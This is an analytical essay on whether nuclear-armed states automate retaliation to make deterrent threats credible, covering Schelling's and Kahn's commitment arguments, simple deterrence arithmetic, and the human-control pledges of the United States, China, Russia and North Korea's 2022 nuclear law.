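# Do States Automate Retaliation to Make Their Threats Credible?

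## What would show that a state is automating retaliation to be believed

A government tries to deter nuclear attack by threatening to retaliate, and the threat works only as far as the other side believes it. Strategists call this belief credibility. Since about 1960 they have discussed increasing it by handing the decision to a machine in advance, because a leader might hesitate to fire back. Automated retaliation here means a system that, once switched on, can order a counterstrike with no further human decision. It is hard to establish whether any state has built such a system to make its threats credible, because governments keep the details of their nuclear forces secret, sometimes deliberately exaggerate them, and may automate for other reasons.

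### Why a threat to retaliate can be hard to believe

The American economist Thomas Schelling gave the problem its standard form in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of a 1966 book on military threats. Nobody doubts that American troops would defend California, but Schelling had met Frenchmen who doubted that American missiles would strike Russia if Russia attacked France. Carrying out that threat could lead to the destruction of American cities. Making the threat is attractive but carrying it out is not, and an adversary can see this. Some of the difficulty remains even after a direct nuclear attack, because deterrence has already failed and firing back would not undo the damage. A surviving leader might well retaliate out of anger or duty, but would not obviously gain anything by it.

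Saying "we really would" retaliate does little to make a threat credible, because the adversary expects second thoughts. Schelling's remedy was to get into a position "where we just cannot help it", or where backing down would be too damaging. Political scientists call this tying hands.

The game of chicken shows why this can work. Two drivers speed toward each other, and the one who swerves loses face. Suppose both get 0 if both swerve, a lone swerver gets −1 while the other driver gets +1, and each gets −1,000 if they crash. Going straight is better only against somebody who will swerve, so each driver wants to convince the other that they can't swerve. A driver can do this by pulling off the steering wheel and throwing it out of the window in full view. The other driver must then choose between −1 for swerving and −1,000 for crashing. The strategist Herman Kahn used the steering-wheel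 image in 1965, while Schelling's own example in the chapter is an army that burns the bridge behind it. The tactic fails if the other driver doesn't see the wheel thrown out, and both drivers die if the other has just done the same.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, apply the argument to computers. A program does not account for the destruction that would follow a launch unless someone programs it to. A leader who turns on an automated launch system can therefore threaten actions that the leader would be reluctant to carry out personally. The paper's survey experiments partly support this idea.

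An adversary cannot inspect another state's launch software, and a government that claims to have removed the human decision may have kept an off switch. Automation is therefore harder to prove than throwing away the steering wheel in a game of chicken, where the other driver can see the wheel lying in the road and knows it can't be refitted in time. Automating retaliation replaces doubt about whether leaders would fire with doubt about whether the system is on and whether they can still turn it off. It adds credibility only if the second doubt is easier to settle.

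Kahn had already described the pure case of automated retaliation in 1960, in a thought experiment that *Air Force Magazine* excerpted in 2014 as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine*. The United States spends $10 billion on a device that can destroy all human life, buries it deep underground, and connects it to a computer with hundreds of sensors around the country. If, say, five nuclear bombs explode over the United States, the device goes off. A second version, the "Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine", covers lesser offenses. The United States writes a criminal code for the Soviet Union, informs Moscow of it, and has the computer set off the machine at any violation.

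Kahn thought no government would buy either machine, because a failure would automatically kill too many people, with no chance for anyone to intervene. The Soviets would also rush to build their own, and the first rule in each side's code would presumably forbid the other side's device. Kahn judged that most decision-makers would sooner accept a large risk of surprise attack, or even accommodate the enemy to the point of surrender. This is one strategist's informed guess about what officials would tolerate, but it supports a useful starting assumption that leaders have the most reason to refuse the design that adds most to credibility.

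### How much belief is enough

A threat does not need anything like certainty behind it. Suppose an attacker gains G if the attack goes unpunished and loses L if the victim retaliates, and believes that retaliation will come with probability p. The attack is then worth, on average,

(1 − p) × G − p × L

and this is positive only while p is below G/(G+L). Above that threshold the attacker does better to stay at home. With G = 10 and L = 100 the threshold is 10/110, or about 9%.

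Most changes in belief therefore make no difference to what happens. At a believed 50% chance of retaliation, the attack is worth −45, and at 95% it is worth −94.5. A rational attacker refrains in both cases, so a machine that raises belief from 50% to 95% does not change the outcome. Raising belief from 3% to 40% does deter the attack, because its value drops from +6.7 to −34. The same formula applies to the game of chicken. Going straight gains 1 if the other driver swerves and loses 999 if not, so swerving is the better choice whenever the chance that the other driver will hold course is above one in a thousand.

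Schelling argued that a threat can deter even if the other side isn't sure it will be carried out. In 1956 the West stayed out of Hungary because the Soviet Union was strong enough, and likely enough to fight, that intervention didn't seem worth the risk. In *We haven't got but one more day*, a game-theoretic study of the Cuban missile crisis, Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) add that a strategist should use the smallest threat that works, because threats can fail to deter or be carried out by accident. A nuclear threat is usually too large, but the strategist can reduce it by making the punishment only probable. This means arranging beforehand to lose control over whether the punishment happens while keeping control of the odds, which they call "a deliberate and controlled loss of control". On this account, a machine certain to retaliate is usually a larger threat than a state needs.

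If a first strike would destroy most of the victim's weapons, the attacker has less to fear, and cutting L from 100 to 20 raises the threshold from 9% to 33%. The threshold may also rise if waiting looks bad. An attacker that expects to be hit anyway, and counts waiting as a loss of 20, will attack if it believes the chance of retaliation is below (10 + 20)/(10 + 100), or about 27%. The defending government cannot observe any of these numbers, so a nervous one might automate to gain a margin it does not need. This makes it harder to infer motives from the arithmetic.

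Adversaries are likely to doubt a state's nuclear threat most, and the state is likely to gain most from tying its own hands, when the threat is made over an ally or a conquest. Schwartz and Horowitz report that scholars disagree about whether nuclear threats work at all in such cases, whereas few doubt that a state would retaliate for a major nuclear attack on its homeland. If a state automates only its response to such an attack, its adversaries' belief that it would retaliate was probably already well above the threshold for deterrence, and some other worry is a more natural explanation for the automation.

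### Would they, or could they?

That other worry is usually about whether the victim would be able to retaliate. An attacker may be sure that the victim would want to, but expect the first strike to prevent it by destroying the victim's missiles, killing its leaders or cutting their communications. An attack meant to kill the leaders or cut their communications before they can order a response is called decapitation.

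The ability to do harm and the perceived will to do it can vary separately, so a weaker force can be feared more than a stronger one. Schelling retells a passage from Joseph Conrad's *The Secret Agent* in which a chemist who supplies anarchists walks past the London police with explosive in one pocket and a hand on the detonator. The chemist explains that he is protected by the police's belief that he would use the explosive, and that having it would not be enough. Kahn saw the same gap between ability and perceived will among nuclear states. According to a passage in a Hudson Institute compendium of his writings, British forces in the early nuclear era could probably have hurt the Soviet Union far more than Soviet forces could have hurt the United States. Yet Kahn was reasonably sure that Moscow did not worry much about the British, while Washington worried a great deal about Moscow.

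The believed chance of retaliation can be treated as the chance that the victim can still strike back multiplied by the chance that it would if it could. If a state has a 90% chance of wanting to retaliate but a 5% chance of being able to, the product is 4.5%, below the 9% needed for deterrence in this example. A state with a 5% chance of wanting to retaliate and a 90% chance of being able to is also at 4.5%. A machine that removes the leader's hesitation raises the first state only to 5%, which is still too low to deter an attack, but raises the second to 90%.

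Automation can strengthen either a state's ability to retaliate or its will to do so, but only strengthening will counts as tying hands. The Soviet Perimeter system, which checked for a link to the leadership before passing launch authority to officers in a bunker, was at least on its face meant to protect the ability to retaliate. Assured retaliation, the capacity to strike back even after a surprise attack, doesn't require automation. It can come from missiles that an enemy cannot find, whether a person or a machine gives the order.

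A state can also show its will to retaliate without automation. Governments have long used people to commit themselves. The Western garrison in Berlin could not have stopped the Soviet army, but the deaths of its soldiers would have made it close to impossible for Washington to stand aside. Predelegation, which gives officers below the national leader advance authority to use nuclear weapons, can serve the same purpose. Schelling thought that proposals to delegate during the 1964 presidential campaign were partly meant to replace civilian hesitancy with military boldness, or at least to make it look that way to the enemy.

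### Where the machine sits

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors, communications links and procedures a state uses to decide on, order and carry out nuclear use. Satellites and radars detect signs of an attack, staff judge whether it is real, a leader decides how to respond, communications links carry the order, and crews launch. Computers can do much of this without making the decision. If software sorts radar returns or delivers a president's order faster, the president still decides, although bad data can influence that decision.

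The usual terms for the human role come from weapons policy. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet last reviewed in July 2026, takes its definition from wording that the US Department of Defense adopted in 2012. A person is "in the loop" if the weapon cannot engage a target until that person has selected and authorized it. A person "on the loop" can stop the weapon, which otherwise acts on its own. In a fully automated system, nobody is in the loop at all.

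A retaliatory system with a person in the loop launches only if that person approves, while one with a person on the loop launches unless that person intervenes, perhaps within minutes. The second arrangement commits a leader only partly, because the launch can still be stopped, but an adversary may reasonably doubt that anyone would stop it in time. "Human control" can describe both arrangements, so the phrase alone does not show whether a state has automated retaliation.

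### Other reasons to automate

A government might automate part of its forces for several reasons besides being believed. Each would leave somewhat different traces.

| Motive | What the machine does | Must the adversary know? | Is it useful to make recall hard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being believed | Takes away the leader's chance to back down | Yes | Yes |
| Speed | Responds faster than people can | No | No; a way to stop a false alarm is valuable |
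| Surviving decapitation | Gets an order out when leaders are dead or silent | It helps, but the system works in secret too | No, as long as the leaders are alive |
| Jammed links | Lets a weapon carry on without contact | No | No; losing recall is a side effect |
| Saving manpower | Replaces crews and watch officers | No | No |
| Cutting cost | Does the same job for less money | No | No |

A state can have more than one motive for automating retaliation. Launch on warning, which means firing after sensors report incoming missiles but before they land, keeps a state's missiles from being destroyed on the ground. Schwartz and Horowitz also count it as a way of tying hands, because it leaves a leader so little time to reconsider. A state that fears a strike on its leaders has good reason to publicize its system for retaliating without them, since an attacker has less reason to kill the leaders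 if it knows that doing so won't prevent retaliation. Publicity alone therefore cannot show whether a state wants others to believe in its will to retaliate or in its ability to do so.

### The four signs

A convincing case that a state automates retaliation to be believed would need four signs: a machine decides whether to retaliate, the state tells its adversary so, the state makes recall hard, and the stated purpose is to be believed. Kahn's imaginary device has all four. Real cases tend to have one or two, and each sign on its own has other explanations.

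Whether a machine decides to retaliate depends mostly on the system's design, so the best evidence is technical documents and testimony from people who built or operated it. Force posture, meaning what forces a state has, how ready they are and how they are controlled, gives weaker clues. In a satellite photograph, a missile on high alert looks the same whether a person or a program will launch it. Declaratory policy, meaning what a government says publicly about when and how it would use its weapons, is weaker still, because claims of human control or automatic response may be false.

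Whether the state told its adversary is the easiest of the four to check. A machine cannot deter an adversary who doesn't know about it. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet leaders build a doomsday device and plan to announce it a few days later, by which time it is too late. If a state has never mentioned automated retaliation, that is decent evidence that it did not automate to be believed, though not conclusive, since it could have warned its adversary privately. A threat of automatic retaliation shows that somebody wanted the listener to believe in it, but it is weak evidence that the system exists. In 1959 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet premier, told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to defend its position in Berlin, "our rockets will fly automatically", and his colleagues around the table repeated the last word in chorus. Schelling suspected that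 Khrushchev may have had no missiles able to reach Washington at the time.

Evidence that retaliation can't be called off would come from the off switch, who controls it, and what happens to an order to stop. Rules can prevent recall just as wiring can. A Norwegian directive of 1949 required officers to mobilize after an armed attack whether or not the government ordered it, and to treat any order to stop as false. In 1940, Swiss soldiers carried a printed order to treat any instruction not to fight as enemy propaganda. Schelling wanted examples of commitment, and both rules look like commitments, but he concluded that they appeared to be meant for internal discipline and morale, with any deterrent effect a possible bonus.

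Purpose is the hardest sign to document. Minutes, memoirs and internal proposals can show why officials wanted a system, but they usually emerge decades later, and participants may revise their reasons in hindsight. Public explanations come sooner, but they are part of the effort to make the threat believed. Experiments can test whether automated threats are more believable, and so whether a government would have an incentive to make them, but not whether any government acted on that incentive. Conventional weapons offer an indirect check because governments discuss them more openly than nuclear forces. If governments automate conventional weapons for speed or to cope with jamming, researchers should first consider those motives, before credibility, in the nuclear case.

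## What the United States, China and Russia promise about human control

The United States, China and Russia have all declared that humans will stay in control of nuclear weapons, but their promises differ in scope. American officials have usually promised human control over every step from the first warning to the launch. The one sentence that the United States and China share covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, and Russia speaks of human involvement in general terms. A state could perhaps automate retaliation without breaking the looser promises.

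Suppose a leader switches on a launch system during a crisis. If sensors later detect nuclear explosions on the country's soil and headquarters stops answering, the system fires missiles without any further human decision. A government could argue that a person controlled the decision to use nuclear weapons, because the leader chose in advance what the system would do and under which conditions. A critic would answer that the leader gave up control by switching it on. Whether the system is consistent with a promise of human control depends largely on whether the promise covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons or also the steps before and after it.

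According to the Arms Control Association, the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body, proposed an early version of the principle in January 2021. It recommended that the key states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons" ("employment" means use). It also wanted Washington to talk to Russia and China about how AI affects stability in a crisis. The proposed statement covered only authorization, and the Biden administration promised more the following year.

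### The American wording of 2022

In *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised "human control and involvement" in every action "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. The promise was one of the measures for reducing nuclear risk listed in this working paper, which they submitted to the August 2022 review conference of the nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty. The treaty, which its members review every few years, recognizes five nuclear-armed states and commits its other members not to acquire nuclear weapons.

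"Informing" refers to the steps before a leader decides, from detecting an attack to setting out the options. "Executing" refers to the steps afterwards, including checking that the order is genuine. The sentence does not explicitly require a person to make the decision, though the drafters seem to have taken that for granted. The word "sovereign" presumably allowed three governments with different chains of command to agree to the same wording.

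The three governments did not say which actions count as "critical". Software that sorts radar returns might count, since a false track could persuade a president that an attack is under way, but it might not if an officer checks every track before passing it on. A government could therefore automate more by shortening its list of critical actions, without changing the wording of the promise. Even so, automated retaliation looks incompatible with that wording on almost any reading. In the imagined crisis system, a machine does all the informing and executing once the leader has switched it on, and the launch order is clearly critical.

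The sentence does not mention AI. It applies equally to a neural network and to a 1960s relay wired to a seismometer, which makes it broader than some of the later texts. The three governments described the promise as consistent with "long-standing policy", so they were claiming to write down an existing practice. The neighboring items on the list concern giving leaders enough time to think in a crisis and preventing accidental or unauthorized detonations. This part of the paper is about preventing haste and error, and the three governments did not discuss whether an adversary might find a human decision-maker less believable than a machine.

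In October 2022 the U.S. Department of Defense repeated the promise, with changes, in its *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, a public statement of American nuclear strategy and forces. The department said the United States would "in all cases" keep a human "in the loop" for the actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use. The executive branch made this commitment alone, and a later president can replace it.

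"In the loop" sounds stricter than "control and involvement", but it fits launching better than warning. Under the Pentagon's 2012 definition, a person in the loop selects and authorizes the target, but nobody selects a target when a satellite detects the heat of a rocket engine. When applied to informing the president, the phrase presumably means that somebody checks a machine's report before the president receives it, though the Pentagon did not say so explicitly.

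The words "initiate and terminate" extend the American promise to ending nuclear use as well as starting it. A crew can't call back a ballistic missile in flight, so terminating mostly means holding back weapons that have not yet been launched. This bears on one of the four signs, whether a state makes recall hard. If nobody could stop further launches, nobody could carry out a decision to terminate, which would be hard to reconcile with the American sentence. The sentence also covers only decisions "by the President". It doesn't specify who decides if the president is dead or out of contact, and it leaves room for predelegation, since an officer with advance authority is still a human.

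The promise appears on page 13 of the review, in a paragraph about accidental and unauthorized use under a heading about managing escalation and miscalculation. Just before it, the Pentagon stated that the United States can launch while a nuclear attack is under way but "does not rely on a launch-under-attack policy to ensure a credible response". Its forces are instead meant to survive a first strike and then retaliate. In this passage, the Pentagon therefore based credibility on the ability to retaliate rather than the willingness to do so.

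In the review's pages on China and Russia, the Pentagon also addressed doubts about American will, acknowledging circumstances in which "the threat of a nuclear response may not be credible". Schelling started from this difficulty, and automation is one conceivable remedy. The Pentagon instead proposed relying less on nuclear weapons in those circumstances wherever suitable non-nuclear options exist or could be developed. It also wrote that American nuclear posture should complicate an adversary's calculations. A machine with a known trigger would simplify them, at least for any attack that clearly did or did not set it off. None of this proves what the classified plans contain, but in the published strategy the Pentagon addresses the credibility problem by means other than automation.

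### The clause that disappeared in 2023

In February 2023 the State Department tried to spread the wording beyond the three Western nuclear powers by unveiling a draft declaration on military AI at a summit in The Hague. Under its nuclear clause, which DefenseScoop's *US trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI* quotes, states "should maintain human control and involvement" for the same critical actions as in the 2022 working paper. A government could let AI sort satellite data and still comply, as long as people kept control of those actions, so DefenseScoop overstates the clause when it treats it as a call to keep AI out of nuclear use altogether.

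The final text from November, the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023), dropped the clause and does not mention nuclear weapons. *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (Depp, 2024) attributes the change to the need for signatures. No other country had publicly signed the February draft, and American negotiators had to deal with many governments that did not want to appear to legitimize nuclear weapons by agreeing on rules for them. Depp reports no government that objected to human control of nuclear weapons. More than 50 countries had joined the declaration by March 2024.

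The deletion is therefore poor evidence that Washington wanted more freedom to reduce human control. As Depp pointed out, the Nuclear Posture Review still committed the United States to human control. But without the clause, other governments lost a potential shared standard. Depp wanted Washington to raise the clause next in the regular forum of the five nuclear powers that the Nonproliferation Treaty recognizes, and expected resistance, particularly from Russia.

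The remaining measures are general. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, explain that "military AI capabilities" include systems that advise commanders as well as weapons, and stress that the declaration adds no legal obligations. Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons policy, worked on the declaration's text. States that endorse it should have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses of AI, train people to avoid automation bias (trusting a machine's output unthinkingly), and be able to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that shows "unintended behavior".

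That last measure comes closest to addressing automated retaliation, since it calls for an off switch, but it is meant for malfunctions. A retaliatory system that fires after a real nuclear attack is working as designed. A state could build one that shuts down on a false alarm but still launches without human approval when the attack is real. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, updated in January 2023, does not explicitly mention nuclear weapons either, as DefenseScoop noted.

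The nuclear wording returned in September 2024, at a second international summit on military AI, in Seoul. Governments that endorsed the summit's "Blueprint for Action" agreed that it was "especially crucial" to keep human control and involvement in the critical actions before and after a nuclear decision. Computing's *China refuses to sign agreement on AI control of nuclear weapons* reports that nearly 60 of the nearly 100 participating countries endorsed the document, and that China did not. The blueprint covered much besides nuclear weapons, so China may have refused for other reasons.

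### What Biden and Xi agreed in Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. Each government published its own summary of the meeting. According to the White House's summary, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), both presidents affirmed that it was necessary to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

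The Chinese foreign ministry's English version, which Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* (2024) prints beside the American one, uses the same ten words. Its nuclear sentence differs only in saying that the presidents "stressed" the need, where the White House version says they affirmed it. The Chinese-language report that Han and Yang filed for Xinhua, China's state news agency, includes the same point at the end of a long sentence about AI governance. In all three versions the nuclear line directly follows remarks on AI, so the word "human" is fairly clearly meant to exclude AI.

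That ten-word line is the only statement on military AI that appears in both readouts. The White House added that both leaders had stressed the need to weigh the risks of military AI and to develop it in a "prudent and responsible manner". The Chinese readout omits this sentence, along with the American language about addressing the risks of AI systems and improving AI safety, but keeps the parts about international cooperation and AI for good. Beijing may not have regarded the military sentence as agreed, or it may have preferred not to publicize a conversation about its own military AI.

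The Lima wording falls a little short of a promise. The two presidents affirmed or stressed the need to maintain human control, but neither readout records a commitment to do so. The three Western governments, by contrast, wrote "we will maintain" in 2022. The word "maintain" in the Lima readouts does imply that humans already control the decision in both countries.

Sullivan (2024), Biden's national security adviser, gave the American account the same day in *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*. He called the statement the first of its kind by the two countries and repeatedly described it as an agreement. He did not believe that anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI. He saw a longer-term danger in two nuclear powers with advanced AI being unable to agree on "basically anything" about either technology, and he considered this "straightforward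 proposition" a good place to start.

A reporter asked Sullivan whether China had changed its position since refusing to sign in Seoul. He replied that the two sides now had an agreement they had not had a year earlier, at their summit in Woodside, California, and left reporters to draw their own conclusions. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* describes how China had reportedly resisted any nuclear arms talks for months beforehand. China's position had therefore shifted to some extent, but the commitment it accepted in Lima was also much shorter than the one it had declined to sign in Seoul.

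The Lima sentence covers "the decision to use" and leaves out both informing and executing. Three arrangements show how much difference this makes.

In the first arrangement, AI software evaluates the warning data, classifies it as an attack and recommends a response. The leader then has a few minutes to approve or reject it. This fits the Lima wording because the leader makes the decision, but it probably violates the 2022 wording because no person controls the actions that inform the decision.

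In the second case, the leader decides with good human advice, and machines then transmit the order, authenticate it and launch the missiles without crews. The Lima statement also allows this, but the 2022 promise requires human involvement in carrying out the decision.

The third is the crisis system that the leader switches on in advance. The ten words don't clearly prohibit it. "Human control over the decision" most naturally means that somebody decides when the attack comes, which would prohibit the system, but a state could argue that its leader had already decided by switching it on. The 2022 wording rules out that argument because it requires people in the steps between the attack and the launch.

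The Lima sentence could reasonably be read as protecting the informing stage indirectly, since a leader who approves whatever the software recommends, with no independent information and no time to deliberate, hardly controls the decision. American officials may well read it this way, but neither readout indicates that China does. The sentence also does not cover ending nuclear use, whereas the Nuclear Posture Review commits the United States to keeping a human in the loop for that as well.

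Nobody outside the two governments knows why China preferred to promise less. China is still expanding its nuclear forces and might want to keep its options open on warning and communications, or its officials might not have wanted to sign wording that three rival nuclear powers had written. When asked whether the incoming Trump administration would carry out the agreement, Sullivan answered, "No, obviously not," and he had no assurances that it would.

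### What Congress wrote into law

A month after Lima, the US National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2025 became law. In Section 1638, Congress declared it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", including the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use. This is the only statute among the texts considered here, and it is a mild one, because it states the policy with the word "should" and attaches no penalty or reporting duty.

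"Positive human actions" is the most precise phrase in any of these documents. A positive action is something a person has to do, such as turning a key, before the next step can happen. Failing to press a stop button does not count, so the phrase rules out an arrangement with a person merely on the loop, which "human control" alone would allow.

In other respects, Congress's principle is narrower than the Pentagon's. It covers executing a decision but not informing one. The omission looks deliberate, because in the first half of the same section Congress welcomed AI as a way to make early warning networks and strategic communications more secure and planning more efficient, as long as "particular care" was taken to keep critical systems from being compromised. Congress could consistently support both AI in warning systems and human control over launches. But a president acting on warnings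 filtered by AI would satisfy this law more easily than the Pentagon's 2022 review.

Section 1638 also covers only "artificial intelligence efforts". Kahn's doomsday machine needed only sensors and a 1960 computer with a fixed rule. If the Pentagon built a similar machine today from simple electronics, it would break the promise in the Nuclear Posture Review, but a lawyer could argue that Section 1638 did not apply.

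### Russia and China in their own words

Russia stated its position in a December 2024 comment to the United Nations on a General Assembly resolution about military AI. According to the Arms Control Association's machine translation, Russia considers human control over weapons with AI "an important constraint" and holds the human decision-maker responsible for the decision to use force. The comment covers weapons and military equipment in general, and the quoted commitment does not specifically mention nuclear weapons.

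Russia then objected to putting other governments' terms into international agreements, including "meaningful human control," "forms and degree of human involvement," and requirements that systems be predictable or explainable. It said that international law does not clearly define these terms. Russia described several ways to exercise human control, and under its approach each state would presumably choose among them.

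Russia's complaint about definitions has some merit. There is no agreed definition of "meaningful" control, and the American phrase "critical actions" is no better defined. But negotiators often settle definitions while writing an agreement, and a government that rejects a term as vague could propose a more precise one. In practice, Russia endorses human control but declines any common standard that others could use to measure it.

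China returned to the subject in a November 2025 white paper on arms control. The Arms Control Association quotes the paper as calling it essential that "human beings take the ultimate responsibility" and that people control "all relevant weapons systems" to prevent unauthorized actions. "All relevant weapons systems" is broad enough to include nuclear weapons, though the sentence does not name them.

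The rest of the sentence could still allow a launch that no leader approved at the time. A leader can take ultimate responsibility for such a launch, just as a commander answers for what subordinates do. The stated aim is to prevent unauthorized actions, but a launch by a retaliatory system that China's leaders had authorized in advance would be an authorized action. Nothing suggests that the drafters had this loophole in mind, since stopping weapons from acting outside orders is an ordinary military concern. But the white paper adds nothing on warning or execution to what Xi had accepted in Lima, so the ten words from that meeting remain the more specific Chinese commitment on nuclear use.

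### The 2026 reports to the treaty conference

The Trump administration kept its predecessor's promise at the next review conference of the Nonproliferation Treaty, in 2026. In a national report of May 2026, quoted by the Arms Control Association, it promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases", both for informing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use and for executing them. The United States told the conference that it had also held a voluntary side event to discuss the report.

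In Lima, Sullivan could not give any assurance that the next administration would keep the promise. That administration disagreed with Biden's about a great deal and could have quietly let the promise lapse, so its reaffirmation is at least some evidence that the wording reflects a settled view in the American government and not just Biden's preferences.

The 2022 wording put a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing decisions. The 2026 wording puts a human in the loop for informing and executing decisions, without mentioning individual actions. This could make the commitment broader, because it no longer depends on which actions count as critical. It could also make it narrower, because one person somewhere in the process might now be enough, where the old text required a person at every critical step. Most likely the change was only meant to shorten a clumsy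 sentence.

Russia's report to the same conference went further than its UN comment because it dealt with nuclear weapons directly. *Messages from Moscow*, a newsletter article from Strategic Simplicity, translates the relevant passage. Russia first noted that, under its military doctrine, the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons. It then said that it ensures "decisive human involvement and judgment in the field of nuclear weapons", with strict control by the highest military and political leadership, and called this approach "an absolute constant" amid technological progress. The newsletter's author knew of no earlier Russian statement of this kind and found this one encouraging.

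With that report, all five of the treaty's recognized nuclear powers had publicly endorsed some form of human control over nuclear weapons. The Russian sentence is broad in some ways, because "the field of nuclear weapons" covers more than the decision to use them and might include warning, communications and launch. But it describes present practice without making a commitment about the future, and it does not distinguish between informing decisions and executing them, as the American statement does. The Arms Control Association's machine translation has "strict oversight" where the newsletter has "strict control". The Russian word is presumably *kontrol*, which can mean supervision or checking as well as command.

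The word "decisive" would rule out a machine launching alone if human judgment must be decisive at the time of launch, but not if it only had to be decisive when the leadership set the system up. Officers on duty who receive launch authority from an automatic system, as in the Soviet Perimeter design, would also count as human involvement. The emphasis on the highest leadership fits that case less well, because such a system is meant for when the leadership no longer answers.

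The table compares the main texts. The last column shows how each one's wording applies to the crisis system that a leader switches on in advance.

| Text | Who made the commitment | What people must control | What the wording leaves open | Does it rule out automated retaliation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working paper, August 2022 | United States, Britain, France | All critical actions that inform or execute a nuclear decision | Which actions are critical | Yes, on almost any reading |
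| Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | US executive | The same actions, for the president's decisions to start and to end nuclear use | Which actions are critical; who decides if the president cannot | Yes, on almost any reading |
| Political Declaration, November 2023 | United States and, by March 2024, more than 50 other states | Military AI in general | Nuclear weapons | Not addressed |
| Lima readouts, November 2024 | United States and China | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Warning, execution, stopping | Arguable |
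| Section 1638, December 2024 | United States, by law | Execution of the president's decision, by positive action | Warning and advice; automation without AI | Yes, if the system uses AI |
| Comment to the UN, December 2024 | Russia | The operation of weapons that use AI | Nuclear weapons specifically; any common standard of control | Unclear |
| White paper, November 2025 | China | "All relevant weapons systems" | Nuclear weapons specifically; automatic action that leaders authorized | Unclear |
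| National report, May 2026 | US executive | Informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use | What "in the loop" means for warning | Yes |
| National report, 2026 | Russia | "The field of nuclear weapons", with a decisive human role | Which actions, and at what time | Probably, depending on "decisive" |

The American texts are the clearest about human control, and they do the most to undermine any attempt to make threats credible through automation. A machine adds credibility only if the adversary knows about it, and Washington has said publicly since 2022 that humans will make the decision. If it secretly had an automated system, its promises would encourage adversaries to expect a human decision, so the machine's inability to reconsider would not make its threats more credible. China and Russia have left themselves more room to automate, but their published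 commitments also favor human control.

### Other nuclear states

Britain promised in June 2022 to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons, however it might use AI in its strategic systems, and joined the working paper two months later. France referred to that paper in its report to the 2026 conference. India's foreign secretary told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in February 2026 that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control", which resembles the Lima wording. Pakistan endorsed the Seoul blueprint and has urged all nuclear states to accept "meaningful human control" over nuclear use, a term that Russia wants to keep out of agreements. North Korea, by contrast, has written a threat of automatic retaliation into law.

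### The Shenzhen declaration of November 2026

In July 2026 the Arms Control Association described all this as a "broad but loose consensus". The states had no agreed definitions and no guidelines for using AI in nuclear operations, and the major nuclear powers were not actively discussing how to put the principle into practice. The association listed no joint American and Chinese wording after Lima.

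A possible venue for such talks has since appeared. Xi, Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump met in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026 and issued a short statement, which the news agency Xinhua published as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). In the last of its four points, they reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and announced that their countries would hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The declaration does not mention AI or human control.

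Little can be inferred from the silence, because the declaration is only a few paragraphs long and its other points deal with reform of the United Nations, oil products and the International Criminal Court. Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that the leaders set out no steps toward limiting arsenals or managing nuclear risks either. The dialogue would still be a considerable change if it takes place, because the last Chinese-American meeting on nuclear arms control was in November 2023 and Washington broke off its strategic stability talks with Moscow after the invasion of Ukraine. Human control would be one of the easier items to put on the agenda, because all three governments have already endorsed some version of it. It would be harder to get Beijing and Moscow to accept wording that also covers the warning before a decision and the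 launch after it.

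## Public threats of automatic retaliation by North Korea and Russia

A law that North Korea published in 2022 requires its forces to launch a nuclear strike "automatically" if an attack endangers their command. Russia has published nothing similar, but in July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former president who still holds a senior post, taunted Donald Trump with the "Dead Hand", the popular name for the Soviet Perimeter system. Both statements conflict with the general promise of human control. Neither is good evidence that a machine would make the decision to launch, and the North Korean clause reads more naturally as a standing order to officers.

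### North Korea's law of September 2022

North Korea's parliament passed a nuclear law on 8 September 2022 to replace one from 2013. Its best-known clause applies when an enemy attack has "placed in danger" the command and control system over the nuclear forces. A nuclear strike then "shall be launched automatically and immediately", following an operation plan that North Korea has prepared beforehand. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* reports that this was the first time Pyongyang had included such a provision.

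Elsewhere, the law gives the leader, Kim Jong Un, sole control of the nuclear forces. *North Korea legally seals its nuclear status*, a report by the Russian state news agency TASS, quotes provisions giving him "monolithic command" of the forces and "all decisive powers" over the weapons. The law also permits nuclear use in many circumstances, including a non-nuclear attack on the leadership. It permits nuclear use even if an attack on the nuclear command body is only imminent, as CSIS's *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons* explains, and it lets Kim use nuclear weapons to seize the initiative in a war.

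North Korea's nuclear law requires a strike only when an attack endangers the command system. In the other circumstances it lists, the law permits a strike and leaves the decision to Kim Jong Un. If Kim had mainly worried that enemies doubted his will, he would have had more reason to automate his least believable threats, such as using nuclear weapons first in a conventional war with the United States. The automatic clause instead covers the one situation in which he might be dead or unable to reach his forces, which suggests that he was worried about his ability to retaliate.

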